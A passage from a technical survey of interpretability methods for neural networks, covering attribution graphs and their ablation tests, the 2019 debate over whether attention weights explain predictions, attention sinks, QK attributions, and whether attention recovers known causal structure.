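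The only nonlinearity left after this freezing is each feature's own threshold, below which its activation is zero. The attribution from $s$ to $t$ therefore adds up all the linear paths between them, both along the residual stream and through attention heads. Dunefsky and colleagues had already worked out the contribution of a single head. If $s$ is at position $j$ and $t$ at position $i$, it is

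$$z_s\, A_{ij}\; e_t \cdot (W_O W_V\, d_s)$$

Only $z_s$ and the attention weight $A_{ij}$ depend on the prompt.

For the prompt "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of", the graph showed two routes to the answer "basketball". One ran from "plays" and "sport" to features that promote the names of sports, and the other ran from "Michael Jordan" to features about basketball. Suppressing the features at the start of either route strongly affected the answer but had a smaller effect on the features at the start of the other route, as expected if the routes run in parallel.

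To include effects that pass through other features, Ameisen and colleagues take the absolute value of every edge and divide it by the total for all edges into the same target. Call the resulting matrix $G$. The strength of a path is the product of its entries, and the influence score of one node on another is the sum over all paths between them:

$$B = G + G^2 + G^3 + \cdots = (I - G)^{-1} - I$$

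This is the sum of path products from the discussion of weights, with attributions in place of the weights. Features that are inactive on the prompt therefore drop out, but cancellation is still a problem because the score ignores signs. Suppose $s$ supplies 2 of the 4 units of input to a middle feature $m$. Suppose also that $t$ receives +4 from $m$ and −2 directly from $s$. The score for $s$ on $t$ is

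$$\tfrac{2}{6} + \tfrac{1}{2} \cdot \tfrac{4}{6} = \tfrac{2}{3}$$

Ablating $s$ halves the activation of $m$ (if $m$ stays above its threshold), so $m$ contributes 2 instead of 4 to $t$. But it also removes the direct input of −2 from $s$ to $t$. The total input to $t$ stays at 2, so ablating $s$ has no effect on $t$.

### How well the graphs predict ablations

Ameisen and colleagues ablated every feature in the graphs for 20 prompts, removing its output from its own layer and the next two, and measured the proportional change in later features. The Spearman rank correlation between the influence score and the size of the change was 0.72. Scatter plots for three of the graphs showed relatively few pairs with a high score and no effect, or with a low score and a large effect. The influence scores also predicted an ablation's effect on the model's output better than direct edges alone, which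 in turn predicted it better than the strength of the feature's activation.

*DifFRACT* (2026) reports a similar test on an image generator, FLUX.1 [schnell]. The test ablated the 30 most influential features in each graph, one at a time, in the original model. The graphs predicted the effects about as well as in the language model.

However, some of this agreement was almost guaranteed, because a direct edge and an ablation both use the same decoder vector, encoder vector and frozen attention patterns. Removing $s$ removes almost exactly the contribution that the edge describes. Ameisen and colleagues say that direct edges are "nearly forced to be confirmed", and that the real test is whether the knock-on effects occur. If a graph shows that A excites B and B excites C, suppressing A will reduce B almost automatically, so the test is whether C falls too. The correlation of 0.72 covers direct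 and indirect influence together, so it may overstate how well the graphs predict indirect influence.

A separate experiment better shows how well predictions hold up over longer distances. Ameisen and colleagues made the same change in the original model and in the frozen one, and compared how the activations responded. One layer later, the two responses had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalised squared error of about 0.4. The differences grew considerably over further layers, and the responses diverged more in size than in direction. The researchers suspect this is because the frozen normalisation can't rescale the other contributions when one changes.

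In the case studies, setting a feature to zero often didn't change the output much, so the researchers frequently set it to a negative multiple of its original value. They also usually tried several ranges of layers and used the one with the largest effect. The case studies are therefore decent evidence for the direction of an effect but weak evidence for its size.

### What freezing leaves out

Freezing the attention patterns means assuming that changing a feature doesn't change where any head attends. For some prompts, this leaves out the most important part of the computation. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku continues the text "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally", and the graph has edges from the earlier "Sally" to the prediction. But in simpler models an induction head makes this prediction, and it attends to "Sally" because the word before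 it was also "Aunt". The graph has no edge for this effect of "Aunt" on where the head attends. Similarly, when the model answered "B" to a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the graph's edges led to the answer from the letter B and not from anything that identified 1945 as correct.

The ablation tests can't show how much this matters, because Ameisen and colleagues froze the attention patterns in the original model too. An ablation that let those patterns change could give quite different results.

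In *Every Component Is a Lookup*, Chen, Plaat and van Stein (2026) also froze the activations of the MLP neurons at their values on the prompt, which gave a linear graph of whole heads and MLPs without a transcoder. They scored each component by how strongly it feeds all later heads, or all later MLPs, and then removed its output from the inputs to those components. In models with 160 million to 6.9 billion parameters, the rank correlation between the score and the damage from removal was 0.72 to 0.96 among components in the same layer. Each score is a total over all the later heads or MLPs, so this result doesn't show whether individual connections are accurate.

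Chen and colleagues also found components whose contribution did not match their influence. Components in the first layer received high attributions whether or not the prompt contained the task under study. The team therefore compared prompts from the names task in GPT-2 small with similar prompts that lacked the task. In layers 2 to 6, components of the known circuit appeared among the main inputs 30 to 70 percentage points less often without the task. The frequency hardly changed for first-layer components, so they behaved like a bias, as source 3 did in the table. Comparing matched prompts is an easy way to spot such contributions.

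Inhibition remains hard to see in attribution graphs because they normally include only active features. Claude 3.5 Haiku has "can't answer" features, which other features suppress when the model recognises a name. When the suppression works, the "can't answer" features are inactive and don't appear in the graph. Ameisen and colleagues found these features by comparing prompts about a known name, Michael Jordan, with prompts about an invented one, Michael Batkin. This method requires a good guess about what to compare, since tens of millions of features are inactive on any prompt.

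### Features that switch on or off

An ablation can also change which features are active. A graph that keeps the original set of active features omits such changes, even if its derivatives are all correct. Li (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*, measured how often these changes occur between sparse autoencoders at neighbouring layers of small language models.

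Most of these autoencoders used a TopK rule, which keeps the $k$ largest positive preactivations and sets all other features to zero. Suppose $k = 2$ and four features have preactivations of 5, 3, 2.9 and 1, so the first two are active. If an ablation lowers the second preactivation to 2.8, the third feature takes its place, and the activations go from (5, 3, 0, 0) to (5, 0, 2.9, 0). A standard attribution graph predicts (5, 2.8, 0, 0). It gets the change in the preactivations right but misses nearly all of the change in the activations.

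Li defines a feature's margin as the distance between its preactivation and the point where it would switch on or off. Margins were often small in five public pairs of TopK autoencoders, so zeroing one feature changed which features were active in the next layer in 74% to 89% of cases. In those cases, the features that switched on or off accounted for 73% to 84% of the squared size of the change in that layer, on average.

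The remedy is to apply the selection rule again. Suppose the features in the later layer have preactivations $p$, and the derivatives predict that these will change by $\delta$. The standard graph adds this change to the features that were already active and leaves the rest at zero. The alternative is to recompute the activations as

$$\text{TopK}(p + \delta)$$

Li calls this the margin graph and proves that it is exact if the layer between the two autoencoders responds linearly to the intervention. The table gives the median error of each prediction as a fraction of the true change, so predicting no change would give an error of 1.

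| Autoencoders | Intervention | Standard graph | Margin graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopK, Pythia-70M, layers 3 and 4 | Set a feature to zero | 0.739 | 0.121 |
| TopK, Pythia-70M, layers 3 and 4 | Halve it | 0.702 | 0.042 |
| TopK, Pythia-70M, layers 3 and 4 | Reduce it by 10% | 0.017 | 0.010 |
| ReLU, Pythia-70M-deduped, layers 3 and 4 | Set a feature to zero | 0.075 | 0.022 |

The standard graph works well for small changes, which is what derivatives describe. It also works fairly well with ReLU, where a feature that switches on starts from zero instead of jumping to the cutoff, so the failure comes mainly from the TopK rule. Cross-layer transcoders fall between ReLU and TopK. Each feature has its own threshold, so it can switch on without pushing another out, but its activation still jumps at the threshold. Li didn't test these transcoders, so the figure of 74% to 89% may not apply to the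 graphs that Ameisen and colleagues built.

When Li zeroed all 16 active features at once in the Pythia-70M pair, the margin graph had a slightly higher error than the standard graph, 0.670 against 0.631. It also saved no time for the number of interventions a single position normally requires. Rerunning the layer for each of 48 interventions took 2.9 milliseconds on a graphics processor, while the margin graph took 10.3.

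Although the margin graph predicted the features more accurately than the standard graph, it predicted the model's output less accurately. Li inserted each graph's predicted activations into Pythia-70M and measured how much the model's preference for the correct verb form changed, in sentences such as those beginning "The author near the cabinets". Over 4,893 interventions, the average error was 0.146 for the standard graph and 0.285 for the margin graph, compared with 0.237 for predicting no change. Even the exact activations gave an error of 0.269, so inaccurate feature predictions don't explain the margin graph's large error.

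This happens because replacing one feature with another at the cutoff changes the autoencoder's reconstruction by a sizeable amount, even when the model's activation vector has hardly changed. In the public TopK pairs, the features that switched on or off changed the reconstruction by 1.25 to 1.72 times as much as the activation vector changed. Normally, the part of the vector that the autoencoder fails to reconstruct changes in the opposite direction and cancels the excess. Li's test kept that part fixed, so the excess remained.

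Ablating one learned feature can switch another on, which counts as influence under the definition used here. But much of the effect may be a change in how the autoencoder represents nearly the same activation vector.

The unreconstructed part matters even more over longer distances. When Li predicted the features in a middle layer, converted them back into an activation vector and used that to predict the next layer, the error was 0.884 for the standard graph and 0.999 for the margin graph. Passing the predicted change straight through both layers, without converting it into features in between, gave an error of 0.053. Attribution graphs have a similar problem. Their error constants feed into later features but receive no input, so the graphs miss any influence that passes through the unreconstructed part of an MLP's output. The loss should be smaller than in Li's experiment because the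 transcoder replaces only the MLPs and the rest of the residual stream passes through unchanged. It may still be another reason the predictions of Ameisen and colleagues got worse from layer to layer.

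## Does a high attention weight mean a strong influence?

Attribution graphs hold attention patterns fixed, but many researchers have read the patterns themselves as a record of influence. An attention weight measures something narrower. Write $o_j = W_O v_j$ for the vector that a head can copy from position $j$. The head's output at position $i$ is then

$$h_i = \sum_j A_{ij}\, o_j$$

and the weight $A_{ij}$ is the share of $o_j$ that arrives. It doesn't depend on how long $o_j$ is or on whether a later layer reads the result. It also belongs to a pair of positions, not a pair of features. A position may hold dozens of active features, and the head applies the same weight to all of them. If the OV circuit maps a feature's direction to zero, the head copies nothing of that feature even at a weight of 1.

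Suppose a head gives a weight of 0.9 to a position whose vector has length 0.1, and a weight of 0.1 to a position whose vector has length 5. Their contributions have lengths 0.09 and 0.5, so the second position contributes over five times as much with a ninth of the weight.

The first position can still have a large influence, because the weights must sum to one. Setting its value vector to zero changes the output by only 0.09, but removing the position from the softmax gives the second position all the weight and raises its contribution from 0.5 to 5. A high weight can matter mostly because it reduces the weight on other positions.

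The effect of a small change in one attention score, before the softmax, is

$$\frac{\partial h_i}{\partial (q_i \cdot k_j)} = A_{ij}\,(o_j - h_i)$$

Moving attention towards a position therefore changes the output only if that position's vector differs from the average the head already produces. If all positions carry the same information, the attention pattern doesn't affect the output. This helps explain the results of the first systematic tests.

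### The debate of 2019

Those tests used an older kind of network than the transformer. An LSTM, which reads text one token at a time, processed the text in both directions and produced a vector for each token. A single attention layer took a weighted average of these vectors, and a final layer turned the average into an answer. Researchers often displayed the attention weights as a heatmap over the words and presented it as the explanation for the answer.

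Jain and Wallace argued in *Attention is not Explanation* (2019) that if a high weight meant a strong influence, the weights should agree with other measures of a word's importance, and different weights should give different answers. They compared the weights with gradients and with the effect of deleting each word on tasks such as classifying film reviews and answering questions about news articles. The average rank correlation (Kendall's tau, where 1 is perfect agreement) ranged from 0.08 to 0.47 for gradients and from 0.05 to 0.44 for deletion, depending on the dataset and class. When they replaced the LSTM with a layer that processes each word separately, the correlations with gradients rose to 0.48–0.84. Much of the disagreement therefore seems to come from the LSTM, which mixes information from other words into each word's vector before the attention layer.

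Jain and Wallace then changed the weights by hand. For one negative film review, shuffling them typically changed the predicted probability by only 0.006. For each text, they also searched for weights that differed as much as possible from the originals but changed the output by at most 0.01. In the same review, the original weights highlighted "waste" and the alternative ones highlighted "was", but the prediction was the same. Detecting diabetes from hospital notes was an exception. When the model predicted diabetes, shuffling the weights changed the output a lot, probably because a few words in the notes were decisive.

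*Is Attention Interpretable?* (Serrano and Smith, 2019) tested the influence of attention weights more directly. Serrano and Smith erased chosen weights by setting them to zero and rescaling the rest to sum to one, then checked whether the model's decision changed. They first compared erasing the highest weight with erasing a random one, in models that attend over the sentences of a document. In 84% to 90% of documents, depending on the dataset, neither erasure changed the decision. When only one did, it was usually the erasure of the highest weight.

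They then compared different orders of erasing weights one by one until the decision changed. Erasing the highest attention weights first usually changed the decision faster than a random order. Ranking the weights by the gradient of the decision with respect to each one was often faster still. In every model that mixed information between words before the attention layer, the gradient order was faster on at least 1.6 times as many texts as the attention order was. In models without such mixing, attention did about as well as gradients or better.

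Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted that the correlations were weak but objected to the search for alternative weights. The model computes its attention weights with a trained component, but Jain and Wallace had replaced that component's output with new weights chosen separately for each text. The average film review has 179 tokens, so they could adjust 179 weights to preserve a single prediction.

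They also pointed out that some of the tasks didn't need attention. With equal weights on all words, the F1 score for sorting news articles fell only from 0.964 to 0.960, while the score for identifying diabetes fell from 0.775 to 0.706. F1 combines the share of flagged cases that are correct with the share of true cases found. It isn't surprising that shuffling the weights has no effect on tasks like news sorting.

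To test whether the weights contain useful information, they trained a simpler network that sees each word on its own and combines the words using weights supplied from outside:

| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anemia | Short film reviews | Long film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simple network | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
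| Taken from the LSTM model | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Taken from an adversarial model | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The LSTM model's weights helped on every task, so they do reflect which words matter. For the adversarial model in the last row, Wiegreffe and Pinter trained a complete network to give the same predictions as the original with different attention. One such network scored 0.906 on the long reviews, against 0.902 for the original, though its attention patterns differed from the original's by 0.405 on a scale that ends at about 0.69. But changing the weights this way was harder than Jain and Wallace's text-by-text search had suggested, and on three of the four tasks the adversarial weights were poor guides for the simple network.

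Part of the disagreement was about the word "explanation". Wiegreffe and Pinter distinguish an explanation that seems plausible to people from one that accurately describes how the model reached its output, and they think attention may often provide the first. Only the second concerns influence, and Serrano and Smith's erasures are the most relevant evidence for it. They show that attention weights predict influence, but noisily, and less well when earlier layers have mixed information from different words. The networks had at most two attention layers, and the erasures tested only the last, whereas a transformer mixes its tokens many more times. Kadem and Zheng (2026), in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, describe how this debate led researchers to move from inspecting attention patterns to ablating whole heads.

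### Including the values

The simplest correction is to measure the length of what a head copies. *Attention is Not Only a Weight* (Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues, 2020) replaced the weight $A_{ij}$ with $\lVert A_{ij}\, o_j \rVert$ and applied this to BERT, a transformer trained to fill in missing words. Earlier work had found that BERT's heads attend heavily to the separator token that marks the end of a passage, although changing these weights hardly affected its predictions. Kobayashi and colleagues found that this is because separators with high weights tend to have short vectors, so the two largely cancel. Across all heads, the rank correlation between weight and vector length was −0.69 for separators and −0.06 for ordinary words.

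Common words also had shorter vectors. The rank correlation between a word's rarity and the length of its vector was 0.75, while the correlation between rarity and attention weight was only 0.06. BERT reduces the contribution of words like "the" through their values rather than by attending to them less.

In a German-to-English translation model, Kobayashi and colleagues matched each English word to the German word with either the highest attention weight or the longest weighted vector. In the best layer, the error against human alignments was 29.8% with weights and 25.0% with lengths. Two standard alignment programs had errors of 28.4% and 21.0%. These errors measure agreement with human alignments rather than influence. Length also ignores direction, so two long vectors that cancel each other would both appear important.

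### Following attention through several layers

Attention in a late layer refers to positions whose vectors already contain information from elsewhere. Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, proposed two ways to trace this information back to the input tokens. Attention rollout multiplies the patterns of successive layers:

$$\tilde{A}^{(l)} = \left(\tfrac{1}{2} A^{(l)} + \tfrac{1}{2} I\right) \tilde{A}^{(l-1)}$$

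Here $A^{(l)}$ is the average pattern over the heads of layer $l$. The identity matrix $I$ represents the residual stream, which by assumption supplies half of each new vector. The result is a sum of path products, like the scores for ordinary weights, but its terms cannot cancel because none are negative. Attention flow uses the same graph and treats each weight as the capacity of a pipe. A path can carry only as much as its narrowest pipe allows, and the score is the largest total flow from an input token.

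Abnar and Zuidema tested both on a six-layer transformer trained to predict whether a missing verb is singular or plural. They replaced each input token with an "unknown" token and measured the change in the probability of the correct answer. In the last layer, this change had a rank correlation of 0.29 with raw attention, 0.71 with rollout and 0.70 with flow, averaged over 2,000 sentences.

The improvement nearly vanished in a larger pretrained model, a compressed version of BERT used to classify the sentiment of sentences, where the last-layer correlations with input gradients were 0.09, 0.13 and 0.14. *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* (2020) also criticises the original comparison for including no competing method except raw attention, and proposes a score that adds gradients and removes negative contributions. Rollout and flow use neither the values nor the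 MLPs, so they can't detect that a head copied a vector of almost zero length, or that the vector had no effect on an MLP's output.

### Different patterns with the same output

A head can also produce the same output with many different patterns. Suppose three positions have one-dimensional values of 1, 2 and 3. The patterns (0.5, 0, 0.5) and (0, 1, 0) both give an output of 2. *On Identifiability in Transformers* (2019) analyses the general case. If a text has $n$ tokens and the head's values have $d$ dimensions, fixing the output imposes at most $d$ conditions on the weights. Requiring the weights to sum to one adds another, so they can vary in at least $n - d - 1$ dimensions without changing the output. For a head with 64 dimensions and a text of 1,000 tokens, that is at least 935 dimensions. *On Explaining with Attention Matrices* (2024) points out that this happens in practice with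 relatively long inputs.

The proposed remedy, effective attention, subtracts the part of the pattern that has no effect on the output. In the example, both patterns become (1/7, 2/7, 3/7). These numbers still give an output of 2, but they sum to 6/7, so they no longer form an attention pattern. *On Explaining with Attention Matrices* proposes a different projection that keeps the sum at one. When *On Identifiability in Transformers* applied effective attention to BERT, most of the attention to separators disappeared, which is consistent with the short vectors that Kobayashi and colleagues measured for separators.

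The model cannot produce all of the alternative patterns. *More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification* (2021) counts a pattern as an alternative only if the head could compute it from queries and keys, which rules out many alternatives. With the keys fixed, varying a $d$-dimensional query can produce only a $d$-dimensional family of patterns, and preserving the output can impose up to $d$ conditions on that family.

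The result also matters less than it seems for questions about influence, because the two patterns in the example give the same output but respond differently to an intervention. Setting the middle value to 0 leaves the output at 2 under the first pattern and lowers it to 0 under the second. The original weights predict this difference, but effective attention doesn't because it is the same for both patterns. Identical outputs therefore don't prove that two patterns are equivalent, and this also applies to the alternative weights of Jain and Wallace.

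### Attention sinks

In modern language models, many heads give most of their attention to the first token of the text, whatever it is. Positions that attract attention this way are called attention sinks. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) recounts how Xiao and colleagues discovered them while trying to save memory by storing keys and values for only the most recent tokens. This worked until the first few tokens dropped out of storage, when the model's prediction error jumped by orders of magnitude. Keeping the first four tokens as well as the recent ones fixed the problem.

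The two-position example at the beginning of this section behaves this way. A sink can have a short vector and contribute almost nothing, but removing it forces the head to copy much more from the other positions.

One common account is that the sink lets a head do nothing when no token is relevant. The head still has to put its attention somewhere, and a position with a very short value vector adds little to the head's output. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* explains that adding a gate that lets a head output nothing removes the need for a sink. *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers* (2025) describes a related proposal, that sinks slow the mixing of information between tokens, but warns that the research is too recent for definitive answers.

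The first token is a convenient sink because every later position can attend to it, while it can attend only to itself. *The Structural Origin of Attention Sink* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) traces sinks to this asymmetry. Later positions average many value vectors, which reduces variance, but the first position has only its own. A few highly active MLP neurons then amplify the difference, giving the first token an unusual vector that heads can easily distinguish. Li and colleagues created sinks at other positions, either by changing which tokens a position can attend to or by increasing the variance of its vector. These interventions are better evidence about the cause than observing sinks and unusual vectors together.

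Other models have sinks elsewhere. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) studied language models that generate text by diffusion, filling in tokens over several rounds and not strictly from left to right. Their sinks move from round to round, but the sink is always the token with the shortest vector. Adding a dedicated sink token improved the models' performance.

*BOS Summary* (2026) cites recent work that argues for a rival account, in which sinks store global information that later affects the output. The first token in an ordinary language model can't summarise the text after it, because it receives nothing from later positions. But sinks also form in other places, such as uninformative patches of an image, where this objection doesn't apply. So a high weight on a sink may mean different things in different heads.

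Sinks also distort rollout. Suppose that in each of 12 layers, every position gives a weight of 0.8 to the first token and 0.2 to itself. Rollout keeps 60% of a position's own share in each layer, which leaves $0.6^{12}$, or about 0.2%, after all 12. It would attribute the other 99.8% of every final vector to the first token, even if the heads had copied almost nothing from it. Abnar and Zuidema warned that both of their methods would be biased towards early tokens in models where tokens cannot attend to later ones.

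### Tests in generative models

Most of the evidence so far comes from classifiers and BERT. In *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, Dangal and Shakya (2026) instead tested four text-generating models with 124 million to 3.2 billion parameters. They added a constant to the attention scores of all articles, prepositions and punctuation marks, in every layer and head. They hypothesized that these tokens relay information over longer distances, so more attention to them should help.

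The largest constant was 2, which multiplies a position's weight by about 7.4 before the softmax rescales all the weights. Average attention to these tokens, measured five tokens back, rose by only 16% to 24%. GPT-2 and the smaller Llama model showed no significant improvement. OPT-1.3B improved by 1.6 percentage points on average at distances of 10 to 30 tokens and got 0.3 points worse at 40 to 90. The larger Llama model got worse by up to 5 points, but that result comes from only two random seeds.

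Dangal and Shakya conclude that function words matter because of what their vectors contain, not because of the attention they receive. The experiment supports this only weakly. They didn't check whether attention had changed at longer distances, where an attention sink could have absorbed the change. They also report the outcome as a change in "degradation", which they define as the decline of attention with distance. If this test used the same definition, it didn't measure prediction quality. Raising attention to a large class of tokens everywhere at once is also a crude intervention, since it could help in some heads and do harm in others.

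In their other test, models had to retrieve a made-up name from among four similar facts. When the fact was 80 tokens back, OPT-1.3B ranked the right name first in 84% of trials, the smaller Llama model in 58.5% and GPT-2 in 10%. Between 5 and 80 tokens, attention fell by 82% in OPT-1.3B, 90% in Llama and 92% in GPT-2, so the models whose attention declined less retrieved the name more often. Dangal and Shakya write that the retrieval results are the opposite of what the decline in attention would predict, but their own figures contradict this. Because the three models also differ in size and design, this comparison can't establish whether attention was the reason.

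*Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) told a model not to use a certain word and recorded where the model attended just before answering. In the cases where the model was otherwise most likely to say the word, the forbidden word in the instruction received an average attention weight of 0.011 when the model said it anyway and 0.012 when it didn't. The words "Do not" received 0.006 either way. Average attention therefore doesn't distinguish the two outcomes, but a difference in a few important heads would be hard to see in these averages, which cover all heads.

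A third study, *LLMs Explain't* (Abdelhalim, Edinger and colleagues, 2026), examined the assumptions behind attention maps. The researchers had hoped to use the maps to learn how language models represent relations such as the one between "Labradoodle" and "dog". But by the middle layers, the vector at a token's position had become much less similar to the token's original embedding. A line in a late attention map therefore connects two vectors that each mix information from several tokens. The researchers also shuffled the embeddings, swapped positions and added noise to the attention scores, and the maps still looked linguistically meaningful.

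The second result is a good reason not to trust a map just because it looks sensible. But Abdelhalim and colleagues give no numbers for the attention experiments and no measure of how structured a map looks. They also didn't test whether the heads' attention affected the output. And a low similarity doesn't prove that a vector has lost the token's identity, since a layer could store that information in another direction.

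### What makes a head attend where it does

An attention pattern is itself an effect of features, and through it one feature can change how much a head copies of another. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, recover part of this influence with QK attributions. They write the residual stream at each position as a sum of sparse autoencoder features. The attention score is a product of the two positions' vectors, so it splits into one term for each pair of features:

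$$q_i \cdot k_j = \sum_{s,\,r} z_s(i)\, z_r(j)\; d_s^T\, W_Q^T W_K\, d_r \;+\; \text{bias and error terms}$$

Here $s$ runs over the features at the attending position and $r$ over those at the position it may attend to. A large positive term means that pair of features raises the score. The method also records how much each head contributes to each edge of an attribution graph, so researchers know which scores to examine.

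In the "Aunt Sally" prompt, QK attributions showed that heads in Claude 3.5 Haiku attend to the first "Sally" because it is a name and, more specifically, the name of an aunt or uncle. Kamath and colleagues then removed the feature for an aunt's or uncle's name from the "Sally" position, but only from the input used to compute these heads' attention scores. The model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted generic names for an aunt instead. The researchers had to intervene on 3% to 10% of all heads to get this effect. Fewer than half as many were enough when they froze the attention patterns of the other heads, which suggests that those heads normally compensate.

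In another case, the model answers "Yes" when asked whether a banana is yellow and "No" when asked whether it is red. Attention heads carry information from "banana" to the colour word in both cases, but different heads do this for each answer. Matching features such as "yellow" and "banana" raise the attention score in one group of heads and lower it in the other. When Kamath and colleagues suppressed a "yellow" feature and added a "red" one in the queries of these heads, attention shifted from the first group to the second, and the answer changed from "Yes" to "No". The combination of two features influenced the answer, but neither feature appears in the attention pattern.

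QK attributions explain a position's score, but its weight also depends on the scores of the other positions. Suppose two positions have scores of 3 and 1, and so weights of 0.88 and 0.12. If a feature at the second position adds 2 to that position's score, both weights become 0.5. The head now copies 43% less from the first position, although no term in its score has changed. Kamath and colleagues can find such effects only by inspecting the other positions by hand.

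Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, account for this competition directly. Their method, ACC++, asks what would have to be missing for a head to stop attending to a particular position. It works in four steps:

1. Choose a head and a pair of positions with a high attention weight.
2. Split the residual stream into the outputs of all earlier heads, MLPs and embeddings.
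3. Split the head's QK matrix into its singular components, and project each output onto each component's direction. Every combination of an output and a direction is a candidate signal.
4. Rank the candidates by their estimated effect on the weight after the softmax, then remove them in that order until the weight falls below a threshold.

The signals removed in the last step become edges into the head. Repeating the procedure for the earlier heads traces a circuit for a single prompt, without a transcoder or a second prompt for comparison.

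ACC++ needs far fewer signals than its predecessor because it measures the weight itself and not only the score. In the task of choosing between "John" and "Mary", the average circuit shrank from 639 edges to 154 in GPT-2 small and from 7,086 to 215 in Gemma-2 2B. Most signals used a single direction. Franco and colleagues also had a language model describe each signal from the texts where it was strongest. The descriptions fitted these texts significantly better than random ones for 63% of signals in GPT-2 small, 50% in Pythia-160M and 31% in Gemma-2 2B, so many signals in the largest model remain unexplained.

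Removing the signals lowers the chosen attention weight by construction, so the drop doesn't prove that this attention mattered for the answer. To test that, Franco and colleagues ablated some of the signals in the names task. This often changed the model's performance measurably, even though it barely altered the residual stream.

The signals also varied between prompts. In GPT-2 small, the circuit depended strongly on the order of the two names, and the same heads received different signals for different orders. On translations of the task into other languages, the models reused many of the same components, but often with signals specific to each language. A head can therefore attend to the correct name in two prompts in response to different signals, and its attention pattern may look the same in both.

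## Can attention recover a dependence structure that is already known?

Another way to test attention is to train a network on data with a known structure and check whether its attention patterns match it. These tests concern dependence among the inputs, and a network can represent that dependence without its internal features being connected in the same way. *Small Transformers Track Bayesian Evidence for Latent Common Causes* (Mohammadpour and Franke, 2026) uses *behind-data causality* for the causal process that produced the data and *within-model causality* for the causal mechanisms inside the network.

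For example, a network that predicts storms from weather records may attend to the barometer reading, and overwriting that reading may change its forecast. The reading would then influence the network's forecast, even though tampering with a real barometer doesn't cause a storm.

### A task that requires the causal graph

The clearest positive result comes from Nichani, Damian and Lee (2024), in *How Transformers Learn Causal Structure with Gradient Descent*. Their data consist of sequences of $T$ tokens. A fixed graph gives each position $i$ at most one parent $p(i)$, which is always an earlier position. They generate each sequence in three steps:

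1. Draw a new table of probabilities, $\pi(s' \mid s)$, for a child having the symbol $s'$ when its parent has the symbol $s$.
2. Draw the tokens in order. A token with a parent comes from $\pi$, and a token without one comes from the long-run distribution that $\pi$ produces.
3. Draw the last token uniformly at random. The network must predict which token would follow it under $\pi$.

The graph is the same for every sequence, but $\pi$ varies, so the network has to estimate $\pi$ from each sequence. To do this, it has to identify which token is the parent of which.

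Two attention layers are enough. In the first, each position attends to its parent and copies the parent's symbol. In the second, the last position attends to all positions whose parent has the same symbol as the last token, and averages their symbols. Suppose the sequence is b, a, a, c, b, a, and the parents of positions 2 to 5 are positions 1, 1, 2 and 3. Positions 4 and 5 have parents with the symbol a, so the network predicts c and b with equal probability. If each token's parent is the token just before it, this algorithm is an induction head.

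Training finds the graph because the gradient favours pairs of tokens that carry information about each other. The push on the attention score from position $i$ to its parent depends on their chi-squared mutual information,

$$I(i; p(i)) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{s,s'} \frac{P(s, s')^2}{P(s)\,P(s')}\Big] - 1$$

where $P(s,s')$ is the probability that the parent has symbol $s$ and the child $s'$. This is zero if the two tokens are independent. Any other earlier token is related to token $i$ only through the parent, and information can't increase by passing through an intermediate step (the data processing inequality). The parent therefore has the highest mutual information with token $i$. For instance, if there are two symbols and each token repeats the previous one with probability 0.9, the value is 0.64 for the parent and 0.41 for the grandparent.

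Nichani and colleagues show that the push toward any position other than the parent is at most the average of that position's mutual information and the parent's, so it is always weaker than the push toward the parent. The parent's score grows fastest until the parent receives almost all of the attention. Tokens without a parent get almost no push, and their attention stays evenly spread.

They prove that after training, each position with a parent puts all but a fraction of order $1/T$ of its attention on that parent, and that predictions become nearly optimal for long sequences. The proof assumes that every transition has some minimum probability, that tokens carry some information about their parents, and that the prior over $\pi$ is symmetric across symbols. It also uses a simplified network that has no MLPs, has most of its weights fixed in advance, and finishes training the first layer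 before starting the second. The researchers also trained all the weights of two-layer attention-only networks and found the same pattern for several graphs.

In further experiments, each token had two or three parents, and the first layer had one head per parent. Each head learned a different set of parents, so no single head's pattern contained the whole graph. Because the heads start out interchangeable, the researchers haven't proved that training always divides the parents among the heads this way.

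Even in this favourable case, only the first layer's attention matches the graph. In the example above, the last position attends to positions 4 and 5 in the second layer, although it has no parent and no arrow connects it to either of them. Someone who read both layers as causal structure would add false arrows to the graph.

Mohammadpour and Franke object that when each token depends on a token at a fixed earlier position, attention that tracks positions matches the true process by design. In their own data, the tokens come in groups of three, a cause and its two effects, in random order. They trained 45 tiny transformers, which learned that once the cause is known, one effect does not help predict the other. To predict the cause after seeing both effects, a network must combine them, so attention must carry information from the first effect to the position of the second, although the causal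 graph has no arrow between them.

The researchers instead found the causal roles in the token embeddings and the residual stream. The embeddings had separate directions for the variable a token represented and for its value, and after the attention layer the residual stream contained an estimate of the cause. Changing this estimate by hand changed the predictions roughly as Bayes' rule requires. Drawing an arrow for each high attention weight would not have recovered the causal structure that these networks represented.

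### Attention over probabilistic programs

In *Foundation Posteriors for Approximate Probabilistic Inference*, Wu and Goodman (2022) compared attention with the structure of short computer programs in which each line defines a variable, often by drawing its value at random. They ran each program many times, wrote the resulting value next to each line, hid some of the values and trained a transformer to infer them. They measured the attention from a hidden value to a variable by averaging the last layer's attention weights over all the tokens in that variable's line.

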